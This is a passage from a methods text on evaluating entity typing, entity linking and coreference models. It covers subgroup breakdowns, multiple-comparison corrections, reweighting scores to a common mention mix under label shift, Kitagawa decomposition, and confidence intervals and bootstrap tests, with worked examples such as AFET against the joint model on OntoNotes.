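Model B's weakness is unseen names, as shown by the last two rows, which break scores down by both name length and whether the model saw the name in training. The first two rows alone would suggest that it has trouble with long names.

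Fu and colleagues' attributes overlap in a similar way. A name that never occurs in training has a frequency of zero and no consistent training label, so separate breakdowns make it hard to tell whether frequency or consistency matters more. Fu and colleagues suggest that some frequent words are hard because their labels are inconsistent. We could test this by splitting frequent words into those with consistent labels and those with inconsistent labels, then scoring each group.

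The categories for entity linking overlap too. Bast and colleagues call a mention rare if the most popular candidate is not the correct entity. They have another category for place names, such as "France", where the most popular candidate is a place but the correct entity is not. Every mention in this second category is therefore also rare. In AIDA-CoNLL, 12% of all mentions are rare, and about three quarters of those (9% of all mentions) are place names of this kind. Wiki-Fair has almost none. A system's score on "rare entities" in AIDA-CoNLL therefore mainly measures how well it handles place names that refer to something else, usually sports teams, while in Wiki-Fair it measures how well the system handles other kinds of rare mentions.

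ELEVANT checks the subcategories in a fixed order so that it counts each undetected mention only once. If a system links only "ACL" in "torn ACL", the mention counts as lower-case, not as partly detected. The totals then add up, but they don't show whether the lower-case letter caused the error. Crossing the two properties would be more informative, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two attributes with four groups each give 16 combinations, or an average of nine mentions per combination in KORE50, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

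### Groups chosen after seeing the results

A researcher who tries enough groups will eventually find one in which a favoured model wins. Eight attributes with four groups each give 32 comparisons between two models. Even if the models were equally good in every group, we would still expect one or two differences to be significant at the usual 5% level. Fu and colleagues also used a method that picks out the groups with the largest gaps, and they did not adjust their tests for the number of groups.

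Some of the results remain significant after a strict adjustment, which divides the 5% level by 32 and requires a p-value below 0.0016. The advantage of a CRF on sentences with many entities easily meets this threshold (p = 0.000018), and Flair's weakness on long sentences narrowly meets it (p = 0.0014). The difference between the convolutional network and the LSTM on long names is not significant at this level (p = 0.012), so the explanation for their reversal is less secure.

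Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the groups before they see any scores. In a doctoral thesis on entity linking, Rosales defined categories of mentions and links, relabelled parts of three datasets using them, and only then reported the results of five systems for each category. Bast and colleagues published their error categories a year before they used them to evaluate ReFinED and REL. Researchers can also look for interesting groups in the development data and then test them on the test set or a different dataset.

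Groups fixed in advance can still be unfair to a particular system. The baseline in the 2023 comparison always chooses the most popular candidate, and rare mentions are defined as those for which this choice is wrong. Its error rate on rare mentions is therefore 100% on any text.

### From a difference to its cause

A breakdown can show that a model fails on names with inconsistent labels, but not why. The model may rely too much on what it learned about each name, or these names may appear in sentences that are difficult for other reasons. The best way to test either explanation is to change one part of the system and see whether the score improves in the group where that explanation predicts it will.

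Fu and colleagues broke down their BERT model's scores by mention type and found that it performed worst on rare names and names with inconsistent labels. They reasoned that more context would help resolve the ambiguity, so they trained and tested the model on several consecutive sentences instead of one at a time. F1 rose from 66.35 to 76.42 on weblogs but did not improve on Twitter, probably because neighbouring messages there are usually unrelated.

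On the five datasets other than Twitter, names with less consistent labels gained the most, as the explanation predicted. Long names gained nothing, and on three of the five datasets they did worse. This is much better evidence than the original breakdown, because more context did not simply improve every group. It is still not conclusive, because names with inconsistent labels also started with the lowest scores and so had the most room to improve. A further test would be to add the same number of sentences from unrelated documents. If the gains disappeared, that would show they came from relevant context rather than from longer inputs.

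## Recomputing scores for a common mix, and how certain they are

We can also use scores by group to estimate what two models would have scored on a test set with a different mix of mentions. This lets us compare results from datasets with different mixes and find the mix at which the two models' ranking reverses. These estimates rely on a model doing equally well on a given kind of mention in every dataset, and they can be very imprecise when a group is small.

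### Accuracy on a common mix

For strict accuracy, we choose a share for each group, with the shares adding up to 1, and take a weighted average:

- Reweighted accuracy = Σg ( wg × ag )

Here wg is the chosen share of group g and ag is the model's accuracy on that group. The shares can come from one of the datasets, from an average of several, or from the text someone plans to use the system on.

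In the invented example from earlier, model A types 80% of names and 50% of pronouns correctly, and model B types 70% of names and 65% of pronouns correctly. If a share *q* of the mentions are pronouns and the rest are names, A scores 80 − 30*q* and B scores 70 − 5*q*. The scores are equal when *q* is 0.4, so A wins on any mix with fewer than 40% pronouns.

The same calculation works approximately for loose macro-F1, which averages precision and recall over mentions. In Deshmukh and colleagues' comparison on Ultra-Fine, Qwen3 beat Box4Types by 0.9 points overall. Qwen3 led by an average of 3.5 points on the three groups of rarer mentions and trailed by 1.2 points on the most common group, which holds 55% of the mentions. The two models would tie if that group held about 74%.

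Comparing totals from different mixes can even hide the fact that one model is better on every group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, two papers test two models on different data:

| Model and test set | Names | Pronouns | Share of pronouns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C on test set 1 | **80%** | **50%** | 40% | 68% |
| Model D on test set 2 | 75% | 45% | 10% | **72%** |

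Model C scores five points higher than model D on both names and pronouns, but D has the higher total because its test set has fewer pronouns. On a common mix with 25% pronouns, C would score 72.5% and D 67.5%.

The paradox can occur only when the two accuracies cover different mentions. The mentions differ when a paper compares a score from the version of OntoNotes with pronouns to a score from the version without them. They can also differ on a single test set if each system's accuracy covers only the mentions it detected, as with TagMe's accuracy on KORE50.

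### Recomputing F1

F1 needs an extra step because precision depends on class frequency. We hold two rates fixed for each class: the recall *r*, and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of mentions outside the class that the system wrongly puts in it. Papers seldom report *f*, but we can work it out from the precision *P* and the class's share *p* of the test set:

- *f* = *pr*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − *p*)*P*)

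For a new share *p′*, the precision is *p′r* / (*p′r* + (1 − *p′*)*f*), and F1 can be computed from that precision and the unchanged recall.

This calculation treats all mentions outside the class alike. If a system confuses companies with governments more often than with cities, we need the full confusion matrix. We can then multiply the counts for each true class by its new share divided by its old share, as Opitz does. Papers on entity typing rarely publish this matrix, so a recomputed score is often a range.

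### Where the two models tie on OntoNotes

AFET beat the joint model on OntoNotes, where "/other" makes up 42.6% of the labels. We can use the scores that Abhishek and colleagues published for ten types to estimate how small that share would have to be for the two models to tie.

Per 100 true labels, the joint model wrongly predicts "/other" 6.7 times and one of the remaining nine types 10.7 times. AFET wrongly predicts "/other" 12.0 times and one of the nine types 3.7 times. Removing "/other" mentions doesn't change the number of wrong "/other" predictions, because these occur only on mentions that are not "/other". Wrong predictions of the nine types could occur on "/other" mentions or on the rest, and the published scores don't show how many fall on each.

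Let *a* be the factor by which we multiply the number of "/other" mentions, leaving all the rest as they are. F1 is twice the correct labels divided by the sum of the predicted and true labels. If all the wrong predictions of the nine types fall on mentions that are not "/other", then:

- Joint model: F1 = 2(34.5*a* + 19.6) / (77.1*a* + 94.3)
- AFET: F1 = 2(41.0*a* + 14.2) / (83.6*a* + 87.3)

The two are equal at *a* = 0.725, where "/other" makes up 35.0% of the labels. If those wrong predictions all fall on "/other" mentions instead, they shrink along with the class:

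- Joint model: F1 = 2(34.5*a* + 19.6) / (87.7*a* + 83.7)
- AFET: F1 = 2(41.0*a* + 14.2) / (87.3*a* + 83.6)

The tie then comes at *a* = 0.81, or 37.5% of the labels. The table shows micro-F1 under both assumptions, with the joint model first:

| Share of "/other" | Wrong labels on other mentions: joint model / AFET | Wrong labels on "/other" mentions: joint model / AFET |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | **0.544** / 0.522 | **0.570** / 0.531 |
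| 35% | 0.594 / 0.594 | **0.606** / 0.598 |
| 37.5% | 0.606 / **0.611** | 0.614 / 0.614 |
| 42.6% (actual) | 0.631 / **0.646** | 0.631 / **0.646** |
| 50% | 0.666 / **0.694** | 0.654 / **0.690** |

Removing between 19% and 28% of the "/other" mentions would have erased AFET's lead. The share of test mentions labeled "/other" would then fall from about 63% to between 55% and 58%. A figure near 28% is unlikely because AFET misses only 1.6 "/other" labels per 100. It would have had to put several wrong labels on many of the "/other" mentions it missed, or add wrong labels to mentions it had correctly called "/other".

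The calculation assumes that the nine other types keep their proportions, that no mention is both "/other" and something else, and that neither system ever predicts the 79 rarer types. Leaving out the rarer types lowers the bottom of the range only slightly, to 34.6%. The most important assumption is that the "/other" mentions we remove are as hard as the ones we keep.

### The label-shift assumption

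The label-shift assumption is that the proportions of the classes may change between datasets, but the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates it with a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. Formally, if *x* is an example, *y* its class, *p* the probabilities in the old data and *q* those in the new data, then *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) may differ but *p*(*x*|*y*) = *q*(*x*|*y*).

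Lipton and colleagues show that, under this assumption, a fixed model's recall and confusion rates stay the same on the new data. The model's prediction depends only on the example, so if the examples within a class are distributed as before, the predictions for that class are too. Lipton and colleagues also require every class in the new data to occur in the old data. FIGER has no pronouns, so we can't use it to estimate how a model would do on a test set that has them.

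The result applies only if the model stays the same. A model trained on data with fewer "/other" labels would probably predict "/other" less readily. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a formula for adjusting a model's predictions to new class frequencies without retraining. The formula multiplies the model's probability for each class by the ratio of the new class frequency to the training frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

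Suppose a model gives a mention a 60% probability of being "/other" and a 40% probability of being a person, and that these were the class frequencies in training. If the new frequencies are 30% and 70%, the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.75. The adjusted probabilities are then 30% and 70%, so the prediction changes from "/other" to person. Reweighting AFET's old predictions does not include this adjustment, so it may underestimate what AFET could score on data with fewer "/other" mentions.

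Someone applying a system to new text may not know the class frequencies there. To estimate them, Saerens and colleagues start with the training frequencies, adjust the model's probabilities, average those over the new data to get better frequencies, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. They tested this on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Adjusting with the true frequencies gave an accuracy of 94.0%.

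Lipton and colleagues instead use the confusion matrix to estimate *p*, the share of mentions that belong to a class. A system with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 should assign the class to 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the mentions. If it assigns the class to 38% of them, *p* must be 40%.

Label shift is a doubtful assumption for entity datasets. A residual class contains whatever a dataset's type list leaves out, so a model's recall on "/other" in OntoNotes is a poor guide to its recall on another dataset's residual class. Differences in annotation can also make recall on the same class differ between datasets. In Porada and colleagues' results, the LingMess model trained on OntoNotes has a recall of 47.0% on generic mentions in OntoNotes but 18.4% in OntoGUM, which is meant to follow the same annotation rules.

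### Predicting coreference scores from the mix

*Conundrums in Noun Phrase Coreference Resolution* (Stoyanov, Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the mix of mentions can predict a system's score on a new dataset. It used one coreference system, Reconcile, and six datasets of news text, two from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) and four from the ACE programme.

They sorted mentions that refer back to something into nine classes. Names and common nouns each have three classes, depending on whether an earlier mention of the same entity matches the words exactly, partly or not at all. The three pronoun classes are first or second person ("I", "you"), gendered third person ("she") and ungendered third person ("it", "they"). To score a class, they gave the system the correct groups for all other mentions, let it link only the mentions of that class, and calculated F1 for the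 links it added.

The table gives the average score for each class over the six datasets, along with the shares and scores for two of those datasets. The shares come from the published counts.

| Class | Average score | MUC7: share / score | ACE03: share / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, exact match | 0.89 | 19.7% / 0.79 | 26.7% / 0.93 |
| Name, partial match | 0.74 | 6.2% / 0.59 | 10.9% / 0.87 |
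| Name, no match | 0.21 | 1.4% / 0.28 | 4.8% / 0.15 |
| Common noun, exact match | 0.67 | 21.8% / 0.65 | 11.4% / 0.68 |
| Common noun, partial match | 0.39 | 18.9% / 0.49 | 10.3% / 0.24 |
| Common noun, no match | 0.18 | 11.7% / 0.15 | 9.1% / 0.09 |
| First- or second-person pronoun | 0.70 | 5.1% / 0.66 | 4.7% / 0.73 |
| Gendered third-person pronoun | 0.80 | 3.9% / 0.79 | 14.5% / 0.82 |
| Ungendered third-person pronoun | 0.48 | 11.2% / 0.49 | 7.5% / 0.48 |

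(The paper prints 0.90 rather than 0.09 for unmatched common nouns in ACE03, and 0.50 in another dataset, ACE2. These must be misprints for 0.09 and 0.05, because the published average of 0.18 is impossible otherwise.)

The pronoun rows show how the label shift assumption can fail when groups are too broad. More than half of the pronouns in MUC7 are ungendered, while more than half of those in ACE03 are gendered, which makes them much easier to resolve. If the system got the average score for each class, its combined pronoun score would be about 0.60 on MUC7 and 0.69 on ACE03. A breakdown into names, nominals and pronouns would therefore make the system look better at pronouns on ACE03, even if it did equally well on each kind of pronoun in both datasets.

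To predict the score on a dataset, Stoyanov and colleagues averaged each class's scores over the other five datasets and weighted these averages by the class shares in the new one:

| | MUC6 | MUC7 | ACE2 | ACE03 | ACE04 | ACE05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Observed | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The correlation between predicted and observed scores is 0.731, or 0.913 without MUC6. Stoyanov and colleagues attribute the poor prediction for MUC6 to its annotation of nouns inside longer phrases. These nouns usually match an earlier mention, so they are easy to resolve. Many of the features that coreference systems use were also first designed for MUC6.

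The evidence for the method is weaker than they suggest when they call it a good predictor. With only six datasets, a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. They also excluded MUC6 after seeing that it didn't fit. All six predictions are too low, by an average of 4.2 points. Predicting each dataset's overall score from the mean of the other five gives a smaller average error, 2.9 points.

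Most of this shortfall probably comes from the formula. Even with MUC7's own class scores, the weighted average is 0.57, compared with an observed score of 0.61, because the overall score is not an average of the class scores. If we correct each prediction by the average shortfall on the other five datasets, the mean error falls to 1.9 points. With that correction, the mix of mentions helps predict the overall score, although six datasets are too few to be sure. To predict a ranking, we would also need class scores for a second system.

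### Splitting a difference between two datasets

We can also divide the difference between two scores into a part due to the mix and a part due to performance within groups. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to compare rates, such as the death rates of two populations with different age structures. For two datasets with shares *s* and *s′* and scores *a* and *a′* for each group:

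- Composition part = Σg (sg − s′g) × (ag + a′g)/2
- Performance part = Σg (ag − a′g) × (sg + s′g)/2

The two parts add up exactly to the difference between the weighted averages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, show that this split is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists use to study wage gaps. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes and groups defined by categories, as with strict accuracy on names, nominals and pronouns. It needs only the shares and rates, so a published breakdown is enough to calculate it.

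The weighted averages of Reconcile's class scores are 0.651 on ACE03 and 0.568 on MUC7, a difference of 8.3 points. By Kitagawa's formula, 6.3 points come from the different mix of mention classes in the two datasets and 2.0 from different scores within those classes. ACE03 has more names and many more gendered pronouns, while MUC7 has more common nouns.

The result depends on whose scores we use to value the change in mix. Kitagawa's formula averages the two sets of scores, but we could also use either set alone:

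| Scores used for the composition part | Composition | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| MUC7 | 4.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Average of the two | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| ACE03 | 8.3 points | −0.1 points |

So the mix accounts for either half of the gap or all of it. The two estimates differ because Reconcile did better on ACE03 in several of the classes that are more common there. Kitagawa's other version of the method reports this overlap as a separate interaction, here 4.2 points.

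*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) argues that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions of an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. A paper that uses this decomposition should therefore report the result with each dataset as the reference. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists other options, such as weighting the two groups by their size. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) criticizes common ways of extending the method to more complicated models.

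To explain a ranking reversal, we apply the formula to the gap between two models rather than to one model's score. In the invented example, model A leads model B by 7.5 points when 10% of mentions are pronouns and trails by 2.5 when 50% are. The whole 10-point change comes from the mix of mentions, because each model's accuracy on names and on pronouns stays the same. We can't analyze the reversal involving AFET and the joint model this way, because their scores by type are available only for OntoNotes.

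### Changes in the data and changes in how it is recorded

Machine learning researchers have developed similar methods for models already in use, whose accuracy can fall as their input changes. *ShapShift* (2026) describes several, including one that divides a loss of performance into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. An extension uses a decision tree to find the kinds of input for which that relationship has changed most.

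Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show why the cause of a change matters. Their model predicted which customers of a music service would cancel. In one test, they increased the number of less active customers. In another, they simulated a database fault that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. They then estimated the model's F1 on the changed data without using its labels. One method reweighted the old data to match the new. Another, optimal transport, matched new records to old ones and assumed that their outcomes had not changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1:

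| Change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active customers | 0.12 | **0.01** | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | **0.05** |
| Both | **0.06** | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost perfect when the customers themselves had changed. When only their records had changed, it was worse than not reweighting, because it treated active customers with a recorded activity of zero as inactive and likely to cancel.

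Entity datasets can differ in both ways. A dataset with more pronouns is like a change in customers, and reweighting can adjust for it. A dataset whose annotators follow different rules is more like a change in the records. The comparison is not exact, because annotation rules change the labels, and Leest and colleagues studied only faults in the inputs. But in both cases, reweighting depends on a given kind of example still having the same correct answer.

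### How precise a score is

A test set is a sample of text, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* mentions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

- *a* ± 1.96 × √( *a*(1 − *a*) / *n* )

Abhishek and colleagues' final scores on FIGER cover only about 507 mentions, so the intervals are wide:

| System | Strict accuracy on FIGER | 95% interval |
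|---|---|---|
| AFET | 50.9% | 46.5% to 55.3% |
| Attentive | 58.1% | 53.8% to 62.4% |
| Joint model | 65.8% | 61.7% to 69.9% |

The joint model's lead over AFET is much too large to be due to the choice of mentions. The joint model's interval overlaps slightly with Attentive's, but even if the two systems had been tested on separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be 1.7 to 13.7 points, which excludes zero. By contrast, the variant of the joint model that treats all training labels as correct beats the full model by only 0.4 points of accuracy, or two mentions.

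These intervals are probably too narrow, because mentions in the same article are not independent. If a system assigns the wrong type to a company once, it will probably do so again a few sentences later. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs.

Intervals for small groups can be so wide that the score is nearly useless. Only 12 mentions in the OntoNotes coreference test set are in copular links (between phrases joined by a verb such as "be"). LinkAppend's recall on them is 83.3% and LingMess's is 66.7%, equivalent to getting 10 and 8 right. The simple interval formula is unreliable for so few mentions. Wilson's formula works better and gives intervals of about 55% to 95% for LinkAppend and 39% to 86% for LingMess. In an extreme case from Porada and colleagues' results, the LingMess model trained on Phrase Detectives has an F1 of 0 on compound modifiers in six test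 sets and 100 in the remaining one, which has only seven compound modifiers.

Reweighting makes this worse if it gives more weight to a small group. The standard error of a reweighted accuracy is:

- √( Σg wg² × ag(1 − ag) / ng )

Here ng is the number of test mentions in group g. The larger version of the OntoNotes typing test set has 651 pronouns among 9,603 mentions. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% on both pronouns and other mentions. The 95% interval for its overall accuracy is then ±1.0 points. If we reweight the scores so that pronouns count for 40%, as in Ultra-Fine, the interval grows to ±1.7 points, the same as for an ordinary test set of about 3,500 mentions. With only 12 pronouns and a weight of 20%, the pronouns alone would contribute about ±5.7 points.

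### Comparing two models on the same mentions

Two models tested on the same mentions tend to find the same ones easy or hard, so we can measure the difference between their scores more precisely than either score. Suppose both models are right on around 65% of 507 mentions, with only model A right on 40 and only model B right on 20. A leads by 3.9 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the interval for the difference is about ±5.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The interval narrows to ±3.0 points when we account for the fact that both models were tested on the same mentions, which makes the lead significant.

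F1 has no such simple formula, but the paired bootstrap works for any score:

1. Draw mentions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some mentions will occur several times and others not at all.
2. Score both models on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

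We sample whole documents instead of individual mentions because mentions in the same article are related. For a reweighted score, we apply the weights again in each sample. This method requires each model's prediction for every mention, which is another reason to publish the predictions.

A significant difference shows that the result would probably hold on more text of the same kind, with the same mix and annotation rules, but not that it would hold on a different mix. With about 8,600 mentions in the final test, AFET's 3.1-point lead in strict accuracy on OntoNotes is well beyond the range expected from chance under the simple formula, but it could still disappear with fewer "/other" mentions.

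### Comparing two models on several datasets

Comparing two models on more datasets raises the chance of falsely finding that one is better. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that comparing two equally good models on 100 independent datasets at the 5% significance level gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of at least one false claim. With three datasets, the chance is 14%.

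How strict the test should be depends on the claim. To claim that A beats B on every dataset, it is enough that each result is significant at the 5% level. To claim that A beats B on at least one of *N* datasets, the smallest p-value must be below 5% divided by *N*. For claims in between, Dror and colleagues recommend two methods. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call them p₁ to p_N. To show that A is better on at least *u* datasets:

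- Bonferroni's method requires (*N* − *u* + 1) × p_u to be at most 0.05. It works even if the datasets are related.
- Fisher's method combines all the p-values from p_u to p_N, so several fairly small ones can add up to good evidence. It requires independent datasets.

The number of datasets is the largest *u* for which this test and the tests for all smaller values succeed. Dror and colleagues applied both methods to Mate and Redshift, two parsers (programs that analyse the grammar of sentences) that had been tested on seven genres from OntoNotes. Mate scored higher on all seven, with p-values of 0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. Counting the significant results gives two genres. Bonferroni's method supports only one, since 7 × 0.0046 is 0.03 but 6 × 0.0376 is 0.23. Fisher's method supports five.

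Fisher's method does not identify which five. Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure for identifying them. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*N*, the next with 0.05/(*N* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it identifies only news magazines.

They also simulated 100 comparisons between equally good models and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When the datasets were independent, counting significant results led to a false claim 96.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Fisher's method and 0.1% for Bonferroni's. When some of the datasets were related, Fisher's rate rose to 23.4%, while Bonferroni's stayed below 5%.

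Many entity datasets share data. The two versions of the OntoNotes typing test set have nearly all their mentions in common, AIDA-CoNLL uses the articles of CoNLL2003, and OntoNotes is one of the sources of Ultra-Fine. Bonferroni's method and Holm's procedure are safer for claims across these datasets because neither requires the datasets to be independent.
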